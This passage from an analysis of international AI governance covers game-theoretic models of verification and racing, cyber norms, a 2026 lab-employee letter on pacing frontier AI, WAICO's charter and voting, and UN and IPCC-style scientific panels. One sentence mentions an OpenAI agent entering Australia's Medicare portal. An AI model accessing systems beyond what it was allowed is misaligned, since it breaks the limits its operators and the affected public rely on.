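With the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table (*T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1), the threshold is 0.25 when δ is 0.8, so inspectors could miss three violations in four and still deter cheating. When δ is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and they would have to catch every violation. Below 0.5, even perfect detection would not deter cheating. Raising the reward for cheating, *T*, from 5 to 9 lifts the threshold at δ = 0.8 from 0.25 to 0.75.

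Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, measures monitoring by delay instead. Violations always come to light, but only after a lag Δ. Suppose that an agreement is worth 1 a year in total and a state's share is *z*. The state earns *a* a year while cheating unnoticed and loses *c* a year once cooperation has collapsed, and it discounts the future at a rate *r*. It keeps its word if

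*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*)/(*a* − *z*)]

With *a* = 2, *c* = 0.2 and a discount rate of 10% a year, a state with half the benefits will tolerate a detection lag of about 3.8 years. With only 30% of the benefits, it will tolerate 2.6 years, so unequal deals need faster detection. A government that expects the next year or two to decide everything has a much higher discount rate. At 100% a year, even the equal deal holds only if violations surface within five months.

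Good enough detection also changes the kind of problem that states face. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma payoffs are the same as before, δ is 0.8, detection is certain, and each state either always cheats or restrains itself until the other cheats. Over the whole future, two restrained states get 15 each and two cheats get 5 each. If one cheats and the other starts out restrained, the cheat gets 9 and its victim gets 4. Restraint is now the best reply to restraint, as in the assurance table. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* argues on these grounds that most supposed prisoner's dilemmas are really assurance problems (also called "stag hunts"), because some means of enforcement is usually available. This is too hopeful as a general rule for states, since the means may be available in principle but still fall short of the threshold.

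### What the calculation leaves out

Restraint is harder to sustain as more states take part. If ten states each have a 2% chance of lapsing in any round, all ten will comply only about 82% of the time, so an agreement that ends at the first lapse would soon collapse. Axelrod and Keohane noted that in larger groups the culprit is harder to identify and each member would rather let others do the punishing.

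The formula also assumes that nobody accuses an innocent state. Suppose there is a 5% chance in each round that a false alarm ends the agreement. At δ = 0.8 the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.35, because a state that complies can still lose the future benefits of cooperation. Even if neither state ever cheated, the agreement would end after twenty rounds on average. Misattribution is a serious risk in cyberspace, where attackers use each other's tools and work through hijacked machines in third countries. Milder punishments do less damage when they fall on the wrong state, but they also deter less.

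The model also leaves out private companies. In the model, states decide whether to cheat, but nobody in the US government decided that an OpenAI agent should enter Australia's Medicare portal. A government may break an agreement without knowing it, or pretend not to know. Punishing the government will change a company's conduct only if the government can control the company.

The most serious problem for AI is that the repeated game might end. The threat of losing cooperation deters a state from cheating if it expects to need cooperation later. But if a secret lead in AI would let a state dominate its rivals before they could respond, that threat would no longer deter it. In the formula, *T* becomes enormous and δ shrinks, and the threshold soon passes 1.

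Fearon objects to sorting issues by game, because almost every agreement requires states first to choose among many possible deals and then to keep the one they chose. The more states care about the future, the easier a deal is to enforce but the harder it is to reach, because they have more reason to hold out for better terms. In Fearon's model, two states each wait for the other to give in. If they must choose between a 70–30 and a 30–70 split, and each loses 0.2 a year without a deal, the expected wait is four years at a discount rate of 10% and eight years at 5%. But states that expect no deal to be enforceable have no reason to bargain seriously. The objection is sound, and the game labels are best used to show whether the main difficulty is choosing a deal or keeping it.

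### Cybercrime and attacks on critical infrastructure

Cybercrime, like extradition, is an assurance problem among most states. These governments want to catch the gangs that rob their citizens from abroad, and will help foreign police if they expect help in return. Cooperation is harder when a government tolerates criminals who attack only foreigners. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil at the request of the United States, but the two countries' cooperation on cybercrime collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. North Korea has little interest in cooperating because its own state hackers steal cryptocurrency to raise money for the government.

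Attacks on power, water and transport systems are a collaboration problem. Each state wants its own networks left alone but would also like to keep access to its rival's in case of war. In February 2024 US agencies warned that a Chinese state-backed group known as Volt Typhoon had prepared for possible sabotage inside American infrastructure and had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. China denied involvement. If a round of the game lasts a year and defenders take five years on average to find an intruder, *q* is 0.2, below the threshold of 0.25 in the example above. The payoffs in that example are invented, so the calculation only illustrates how slow detection undermines restraint.

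A promise not to cause blackouts should be easier to keep than a promise not to prepare for them. A blackout is obvious, even when it is unclear who caused it, whereas preparation consists of covert access to networks, which looks like ordinary spying. States are unlikely to accept a rule against all intrusion because it would require them to give up spying.

### The pace of frontier AI

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They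 worried mainly that AI systems might begin to design their successors faster than people can understand or control them. The signatories describe each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (text reproduced by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the labs' situation the "classic prisoner's dilemma". The letter does not establish that, because a state or company that slows down alone also gets the worst payoff in an assurance problem. The games differ in what a developer would do if it knew that its rivals had stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma it would continue in order to capture the market, while in an assurance problem it would stop too, for example because it expects the winner to lose control of its own system. Leo Gao,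 an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Anyone who believes this has the preferences of an assurance problem, but investors and governments may not share those preferences.

Verification must be better in a prisoner's dilemma than in an assurance problem. In both, developers need enough evidence to calm their fears about each other, but in a prisoner's dilemma they also need a high enough chance of catching cheaters, who have a strong incentive to hide.

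*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how teams racing to build AI could cause a disaster even if they all understand the danger. In the model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival.

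When everyone can see everyone's capability, the leader takes only as much care as it can without being overtaken. Suppose the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety level *s*. The runner-up could win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, and that win would be worth about *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the level of enmity. The runner-up therefore lets the leader win if *s* is no higher than *d*/*e*, and the leader chooses that level, or 1 if *d*/*e* is larger. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With the same lead and enmity of 1, which makes losing as bad as a disaster, the chance rises to 80%.

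Adding more teams can also increase the danger, and the expected risk rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, so openness does not always help. This finding concerns knowledge of capabilities in a race without rules, not the information inspectors would provide by checking compliance with a limit. The model makes strong assumptions: the first AI settles everything, a disaster is equally bad for everyone, the race happens once, and the teams cannot make agreements. It therefore describes what a pacing agreement would have to prevent but does not show whether one would hold.

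The two governments that would have to make such an agreement say they do not want one. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He argued in a social media post that China would benefit most if the United States slowed down (NDTV Profit, *'Traitors, Beware'*). After Xi visited Washington later that month, Trump repeated that there would be no brakes and put the American lead at a year or more (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In the racing model, a lead that long would let the leader take more care.

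China's foreign ministry said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). The state-backed *Global Times* went further and treated Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold China back (Mint, *AI development pace debate grows*). On 2 December Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount" (Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, 2026).

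If the American and Chinese governments mean what they say, they face neither a collaboration nor an assurance problem. Each prefers a race to a joint slowdown, which game theorists call deadlock. In the formula, *P* (the payoff from a race) is now larger than *R* (the payoff from a joint slowdown), so a state caught cheating loses nothing, and no amount of verification will produce restraint. A freeze at today's gap would preserve the American lead, so Beijing has little reason to accept it, and Washington would be just as reluctant to accept a slowdown that let China catch up.

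Public refusals are weak evidence of what a government would accept in private, though, because negotiators gain by hiding how far they would compromise. China's internet regulator has warned, in a framework that Mint mentions, that AI could develop beyond human control. At the September summit the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which suggests they see some shared danger.

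Preferences can also change with new knowledge. Stein notes that nineteenth-century governments used quarantine rules against each other in trade disputes while nobody knew how cholera or yellow fever spread. Once scientists had identified the microbes and mosquitoes responsible, states could agree on common rules. Scientists have not yet established how likely advanced AI is to escape human control, so Trump and Gao can dismiss the signatories' fears without contradicting settled science.

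## Who may join and who decides

Governments that want an agreement have to settle who will belong to it and how members will make decisions. A treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the leading developers. But if a treaty needed the approval of all 193 UN members, it might never be adopted.

### Five design choices

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal argued that states deliberately shape institutions to fit the problems they face. Anyone who understands the problem should then be able to predict much of the design. Their sixteen conjectures link five features of institutions to features of the problem. The table lists those about uncertainty, enforcement and the number of actors.

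| Design choice | What states must settle | Conjectures |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Who may join | Stricter when cheating pays, or when states do not know what applicants want |
| Scope | Which issues to cover | Wider when members are many and varied, or when cheating pays |
| Centralization | Which tasks to give a common body | Greater when conduct is hard to see, the subject is poorly understood, members are many or cheating pays |
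| Control | How members take decisions | Less for each member as numbers grow, more for those that contribute most, and more for each when the subject is poorly understood |
| Flexibility | How the rules adapt to surprises | Greater when the future is uncertain, less as numbers grow |

Restricting membership can reduce cheating because members can turn away states that would benefit from the others' restraint while exercising none. Entry conditions also show whether applicants intend to cooperate. Andrew Kydd, writing about NATO in the same issue of the journal, argued that the alliance's demands on applicants in the 1990s, such as settling quarrels with their neighbours, were burdensome enough that only governments that meant to cooperate would meet them.

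When states cannot see what others are doing, a central body can collect reports or send inspectors. This does not help when nobody knows how the subject itself will develop, as with AI, so states should then prefer terms they can adjust later. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner, also in that issue, studied escape clauses that let a government temporarily raise a tariff when imports surge. They argued that governments would use such clauses all the time unless doing so carried some penalty.

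The number of members matters partly for practical reasons. If states exchange security warnings in pairs, ten states need 45 channels and 193 need 18,528, whereas a central office needs only one channel to each state. Larger groups also have more difficulty adopting texts by consensus, because any member can block a text by objecting. If each member had an independent 1% chance of objecting, a group of ten would adopt about 90% of its texts and a group of 193 about 14%.

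The conjectures conflict when applied to frontier AI. The temptation to cheat is a reason for a small club with fixed rules and strong monitoring, but the speed of change is a reason for loose terms, which make it easier to pass off cheating as adjustment. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal consider each condition with the others held constant, so their theory cannot settle which should take priority.

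### Power, copying and history

Some institutions have rules that states would be unlikely to choose today. Five states have held permanent seats and vetoes on the UN Security Council since 1945, while India, now the most populous country, has neither. The permanent membership reflects who won the Second World War, and it has lasted because any amendment to the UN Charter needs ratification by all five.

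Power can also shape an institution before anyone negotiates its rules. Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that a few strong states can set up their own arrangement and so remove the status quo for everyone else. Other states then join because staying out is now worse than joining, even if they preferred things as they were. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal allow for inequality among members, so they expect large contributors to have more control. Gruber's objection goes further, because it implies that a large membership does not show that the institution solved a problem its members had.

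States also copy the designs of existing institutions. Karen Alter has traced how governments in Latin America and Africa modelled regional courts on the European Court of Justice. Copying saves effort and looks respectable, but the design may suit the borrower badly. Alexander Wendt, commenting on the rational design project in the same journal issue, argued that states may pick rules because they seem legitimate, whether or not they are efficient. Voting rules are a plausible example. Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love (2024), in *Voting rights in treaties*, note that agreements typically give each member state one vote, so a new organization that does the same may be following custom.

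The theory offers sixteen conjectures, so an analyst can usually find one that fits an existing institution. Koremenos later ran a more demanding test on a sample of agreements from the UN's treaty collection. Only about half provided any way to settle disputes, and in most of these, states faced uncertainty or a temptation to cheat. That pattern is hard to explain by copying alone. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining differences across many agreements than why one organization has a particular rule.

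### Breadth against depth

Membership also affects how much an agreement can demand. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom examined this trade-off in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). Suppose three states are negotiating how many inspections a year their AI laboratories must accept. State A would agree to up to ten, B to up to eight and C to up to two.

| Agreement | A | B | C | Total |
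|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, same rule for both | 8 | 8 | none | 16 |
| All three, same rule for all | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| All three, each with its own obligation | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 |

If every member must accept the same number, bringing in C cuts the total from 16 to 6, so the agreement becomes broader but shallower. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended starting with the states that most want to cooperate and admitting others later, as their preferences move closer to the founders'. A and B would set the rule at eight, and C would join on those terms when it was ready. If loosening a rule takes a large majority, newcomers cannot easily undo what the founders agreed. The European Union grew roughly in this way, from six members in the 1950s to 27.

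Michael Gilligan replied in 2004, in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, that the trade-off depends on requiring all members to adopt the same policy. If members can take on different obligations, as in the last row of the table, adding C gains two inspections and loses none. For example, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, and a fund later helped them pay for substitutes. Every UN member has ratified it, and production of the worst chemicals has almost stopped.

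Gilligan's argument works less well where one state's restraint depends on another's. State A may accept ten inspections only if B accepts about as many, since inspections could slow A down while B catches up. Such relative gains are a serious concern between the United States and China. Unequal obligations also don't help when the weakest member determines everyone's safety. If C hosts a dangerous laboratory, 18 inspections in A and B will not make up for the ones C refused. Neither difficulty is severe for sharing software patches or training engineers, so a broad agreement with varied obligations makes more sense there than for limits on frontier models.

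### WAICO's charter

WAICO is an unusually clear case of a government choosing broad membership. *Интеллектуальное большинство*, Anna Sytnik's September 2026 article in the newspaper *Kommersant*, sets out the main terms of the founding agreement, which Russia's foreign ministry published. Any state may join. The organization deals only with civilian uses of AI, and its aims include safety, international cooperation and narrowing the digital divide. According to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, the agreement does not make members' political systems or values a condition of entry.

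The two permanent organs are a council of all members, which takes the decisions, and a secretariat in Shanghai, which carries them out. According to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, the European standards bodies' office in China, the council can also create working groups and admit other states and intergovernmental organizations as observers. The council elects a chairperson each year "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, points out that the agreement does not define the chairperson's powers, presumably leaving them to later rules of procedure.

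Each member has one vote. Two-thirds of the members must be present for the council to decide anything, and they must first seek consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, the council can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Magliveras thinks the article containing these rules may cause problems early on.

Once all 38 founders are full members, 26 of them will make a quorum. If exactly 26 attend and all of them vote, 18 can carry a decision, although that is fewer than half the membership. If all 38 vote, it takes 26 votes to pass a proposal and 13 to block one. China has no veto, but the African founders, of whom there are at least 13, could block a proposal by voting together.

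Rational design theory predicts more control for the largest contributor, so WAICO's equal votes are unexpected. The International Monetary Fund fits the prediction. Its members' votes depend largely on their financial shares, and the United States, with about a sixth of the votes, can block the most important decisions by itself. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* treats the distribution of votes and the majority required as separate choices, and WAICO's founders could have given China more votes while keeping the same majority requirement. They may have chosen equal votes because it was customary. Equal votes also make the organization more attractive to governments that complain of having no say elsewhere.

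China has other sources of influence. It hosts the headquarters and serves as depositary, the government that receives and records members' acceptances. The agreement calls for regional balance in staffing the secretariat but, as Sytnik notes, does not require the regions to take turns. It also does not create a permanent independent body of scientific advisers, even though WAICO intends to help align technical standards. Those who prepare the drafts may therefore have more influence than those who vote on them.

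WAICO's members pay annual dues. The organization can also earn income from joint projects and, with the council's approval, accept voluntary funds from states, companies and individuals. The agreement does not limit how much a single donor may give, require a public register of gifts, or include a separate procedure for conflicts of interest. A large Chinese company could in principle pay for much of the programme on standards that it would later have to meet, though a council majority could refuse the gift.

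WAICO's members settle disputes through consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. This is unsurprising given Koremenos's findings, because WAICO's planned activities are mainly training, joint projects, coordination of standards and matching countries that need AI with suppliers. A member that neglects these activities harms itself more than it harms the others, so there is little to arbitrate. Open membership makes sense for the same reason, since a free rider on a training programme does the other members little harm.

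The limit to civilian uses excludes most collaboration problems, such as mutual restraint in military AI, and lets military rivals take part in the same organization. But the limit is hard to maintain when the same model can do both civilian and military work. At a November meeting in Beijing, which Tehran Times calls WAICO's first summit, an Iranian foreign ministry official condemned the military use of AI and asked governments to treat its risks with the utmost seriousness. The Iranian delegation also proposed a department for AI ethics and called for fair access to models and computing power. The request for access fits the charter well, but if other members took up the military question, they would have to read the charter loosely or change it.

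### From signature to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. No country had formally announced that it would join until 29 signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, the eve of the next conference, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The signatories included ten African and twelve Asian states, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

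Dominica signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 30 July. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed the next day, according to Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By 12 August, China's foreign minister was referring to 38 founding states. None belongs to the G7 or the European Union. Bangladesh chose observer status, and Singapore was still considering its invitation in September. Seven of the eleven members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, signed, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not.

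A signature usually commits a government only to consider ratification, and many founders had not finished their domestic procedures by September. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, in a decision printed in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first to ratify and would keep working to make WAICO operational, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). Russia's government then accepted the agreement and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, as Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported on 18 November.

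It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date it takes effect, but gives the same date for the Russian government's resolution accepting it, so the article may conflate the two. Treaties with many parties normally require a set number of ratifications, so one government's resolution would bring such a treaty into force only if it supplied the last one needed. It is safer to treat 26 November as the date of Russia's acceptance. The Beijing meeting does not show that the agreement is in force, since signatories can meet to prepare an organization before its treaty takes effect.

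### Coding fifteen instruments

Shortly before the signing, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault et al., 2026) tried to measure how WAICO's proposed design differed from existing instruments and institutions. The five researchers, four of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chose fifteen prominent ones from Western-led groups, the UN system, the developing world and China, and coded each from a public document.

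They recorded who may enter and scored breadth of membership from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to all states. For formalization, each case earned one point apiece for a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They then rated how strongly each document emphasized seven families of principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the ratings into an index:

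orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A document that stressed only rights and safety would score −2, and one that stressed only the other three would score +3.

| Instrument | Orientation | Breadth | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
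| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Western-led bodies tended to have narrower membership and to emphasize rights and safety. None of the eight made development a central aim, but six of the other seven did. On Guey and colleagues' map, only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combine universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. The initiative is a declaration, so WAICO would be the first organization to combine them. In their view, its founders accept "normative thinness as the price of breadth", the trade-off that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described.

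The gap on the map is real but small. UNESCO's recommendation is open to every state, earns top marks for development and scores +1.0, only half a point below the Chinese initiative. A slightly different judgement about one principle would give the two the same score. The index also subtracts two families of principles from three, so zero is not its midpoint, and a document that stresses every family equally scores +1. This makes it easier for a broad statement of good intentions to score on WAICO's side.

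Guey and colleagues concede that they did not test whether independent coders would agree, and that they coded WAICO from a founding statement but several of the others from negotiated legal texts. Early declarations tend to promise a bit of everything. Their fifteen cases are also a small part of the field, in which another study counted more than a hundred bodies. They did not code the International Telecommunication Union, which is open to all states and works on the digital divide, but they argue that it would sit near the centre of the map.

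The paper's draft dates from June 2026, a month before the agreement was signed, so its low formalization score is out of date. The signed agreement is a public charter with voting rules, defined members and a secretariat. It would score at least four points on the same scale, although much of this has yet to be put into practice. The paper also predicted that the members would be mostly developing countries missing from Western-led bodies, that there would be no test of values for entry, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly advanced economies. The first two predictions have held so far. The third has roughly held, though Brazil and Serbia belong to both groups.

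### Access or influence

Xi Jinping presented WAICO at the July conference as China's response to the call of the Global South, the developing countries that own few of the most capable models or the chips to run them. Guterres told the same audience that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The offer has some substance, as China promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, centres for applying AI in partnership with regional groups, and a weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 states. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua, lists the training and the stronger voice for poorer countries among the conference's main achievements.

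The UN offers that voice to 193 states, but it has no chips, cloud capacity or model licences to distribute. Sytnik gives this as the reason for founding another body. This is a good functional explanation, and it fits with many governments putting shared capacity ahead of restraint. But it does not explain why China needed a treaty and a council to give away training places when it could offer them to each country directly.

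The suspicious view is that WAICO will help China spread its own technical standards. Sytnik, who writes for a Russian audience and broadly favours Russian membership, nevertheless describes a long-running policy of placing Chinese experts on standards committees and writing Chinese requirements into contracts and aid programmes. Engineers who train on one country's models are also likely to keep buying them. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the organization can shape how the world uses AI without formal authority, and warns against dismissing its founding as theatre.

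Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, suggests it may be a mistake to start by treating WAICO mainly as a norm-setting body, because governance and standards are only one part of its programme, alongside development and cooperation on innovation. Another assessment in the same collection calls China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective so far but warns against ignoring it. Guey and colleagues, who considered WAICO as a rival to Western clubs and as a complement to the UN, thought it most likely to become "a caucus with an address", where developing countries would agree on positions to take to larger forums.

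The two readings are compatible, because China gains influence by supplying something that other governments want. The support members receive will be better evidence of that influence than the charter. Poorer members will have gained more options if they can accept the places, models and computing power and still choose their suppliers freely. But equal votes will give other members little influence if the working groups mostly adopt Chinese standards and Chinese donors pay for most of the work. A council vote against Beijing's wishes would suggest that other members do have influence, though deciding by consensus may hide such disagreements.

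In November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join Waico, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, which summarizes a *South China Morning Post* report. The Trump administration has been building its own coalition, Pax Silica, and is unlikely to accept. The United States would have one vote on the council, the same as Dominica, which has about 70,000 people.

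## Scientific panels, summits and dialogues

WAICO's council will be able to take decisions, but most other international bodies that deal with AI can only publish assessments, hold meetings and issue non-binding statements. These may still affect what governments do later. Agreed facts leave governments less to argue about, regular meetings keep a subject on ministers' agendas, and a vote or a refused signature shows a government's position. Officials and scientists who already know each other also find it easier to work together in an emergency.

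### How experts change what governments want

The American political scientist Peter Haas explained in 1992 how experts gain influence over diplomacy. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognized specialists who share values, beliefs about a problem's causes, standards of evidence, and a broad idea of what policy should achieve. When a problem is new and technical, governments often do not know their own interests, so they ask these specialists for advice. The specialists' influence lasts longer if they get posts in ministries.

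Haas had earlier studied the Mediterranean, where coastal states agreed in the 1970s to control pollution. Algeria's government at first suspected that the controls would hold back its industry. The UN's environment programme paid for equipment and training in the poorer countries, and marine scientists there began to press their governments to act. Algeria and Egypt came to support the plan, and Haas found the strongest support in countries where the scientists had gained influence in government.

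Realists can answer that governments choose which experts to hear, and that a ministry will rarely promote specialists whose advice would mean giving up an advantage over a rival. AI researchers also fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community poorly. They share methods, but they disagree in public about how likely advanced systems are to escape control and what to do about that risk.

### The bargain behind the climate panel

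The usual model for a scientific body on AI is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. Its authors assess published studies in long reports and do no new research. Governments then approve each line of a short summary for policymakers.

Approval takes place in a meeting of all member governments, which often runs through the night. Every sentence needs consensus. The scientists who drafted the chapters are in the room and can refuse wording that contradicts their findings. Governments accept the chapters as a whole without editing them. A delegation that has approved a sentence finds it awkward to dispute the same point later in treaty talks.

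The procedure is slow. An assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke, who formerly negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Approval has also become harder as climate change has grown more politicized.

Government approval can also weaken the text. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the 2014 report, wrote afterwards that governments had cut nearly three quarters of the summary's text on that subject because they could not agree on anything else. The full chapter kept the material, but fewer officials read the chapters than the summary. The passages dealt with the conduct of states, so governments had more reason to cut them than the passages on physics. A similar procedure for AI would put the most pressure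 on findings about which countries and companies hold power.

### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution creating an AI panel. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They write an annual report that must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and they may not deal with military AI. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

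According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, developing countries wanted to guide the panel's administration and have more influence over nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both groups wanted to protect the experts from large technology companies. They settled on a vague text that does not specify how the panel should draft its reports or resolve disagreements. Governments set such rules for the IPCC themselves.

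The Secretary-General's office chose its 40 nominees for the AI panel from more than 2,600 candidates, according to a UN release in EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). When the list reached the General Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 members voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

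The American delegate called the panel and its companion forum, the Global Dialogue, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She also objected to the UN trying to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition, an argument about relative power that a realist would expect. Two Americans sit on the panel. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said helped manage a state-owned bank. The vote made these governments' positions clearer than the consensus of the previous August had, though it did not change the outcome.

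### What the panel found

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. Ressa said at the launch that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments must either act now on thin evidence or wait and risk being too late. Part of the difficulty is that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Drug and aircraft makers, by contrast, face independent assessment.

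The panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that few include a way to measure whether they work. It also reported that no reliable way exists to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that existing tests give inaccurate estimates of the risks of agents. Many governments could not use better evidence if they had it. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance, and adds that most advanced economies lack technical staff too.

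The panel's report was written quickly but still became dated soon afterwards. It recorded a rise in the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In November Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model, with the help of tools. The panel has begun to issue short thematic briefs between annual reports, but these undergo less scientific scrutiny.

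Governments did not draft the report, but the pressure to compromise remained. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people from different backgrounds had to agree on it and the most contested claims needed the most negotiation. The report is therefore best read as a minimum statement of the members' concerns, and even then they affirm only broad agreement with it as a whole.

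Bengio said that recommendations would politicize the panel's work and damage its ability to supply evidence. The report still comes close to making a recommendation when it describes existing summits and networks as partial and ad hoc and calls a UN-based platform a promising option for more continuous talks. UN agencies would gain from such a platform, and their officials served as rapporteurs, so this passage deserves more caution than the findings on testing.

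### Two reports on AI and their independence

Governments commissioned a similar effort to the UN panel, the *International AI Safety Report*, at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, published an interim edition, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, in May 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The latest, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine states, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

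| | IPCC | AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the leading experts | A bureau that governments elect | Britain chose the chair | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who has the last word on the summary | Governments and authors, line by line | The chair and writers | The panel's members |
| Time between full reports | Six to seven years | About a year | A year |
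| Subject | Climate change | General-purpose AI, mainly its risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |

Governments don't have to approve the wording of either AI report, as they do with the IPCC's summaries, so the reports' writers have more freedom. Both reports still depend on governments in other ways. The British government hosts the Safety Report's secretariat. The UN panel relied on money from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm. A UN office coordinates the panel's staff, though those who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. The General Assembly can also reconsider the panel's terms of reference in 2027, before its members' appointments end in 2029, and the panel might not survive that review if it had offended many governments.

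The panel's independence from industry is less secure. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Excluding such people would deprive the panel of knowledge that few outsiders have.

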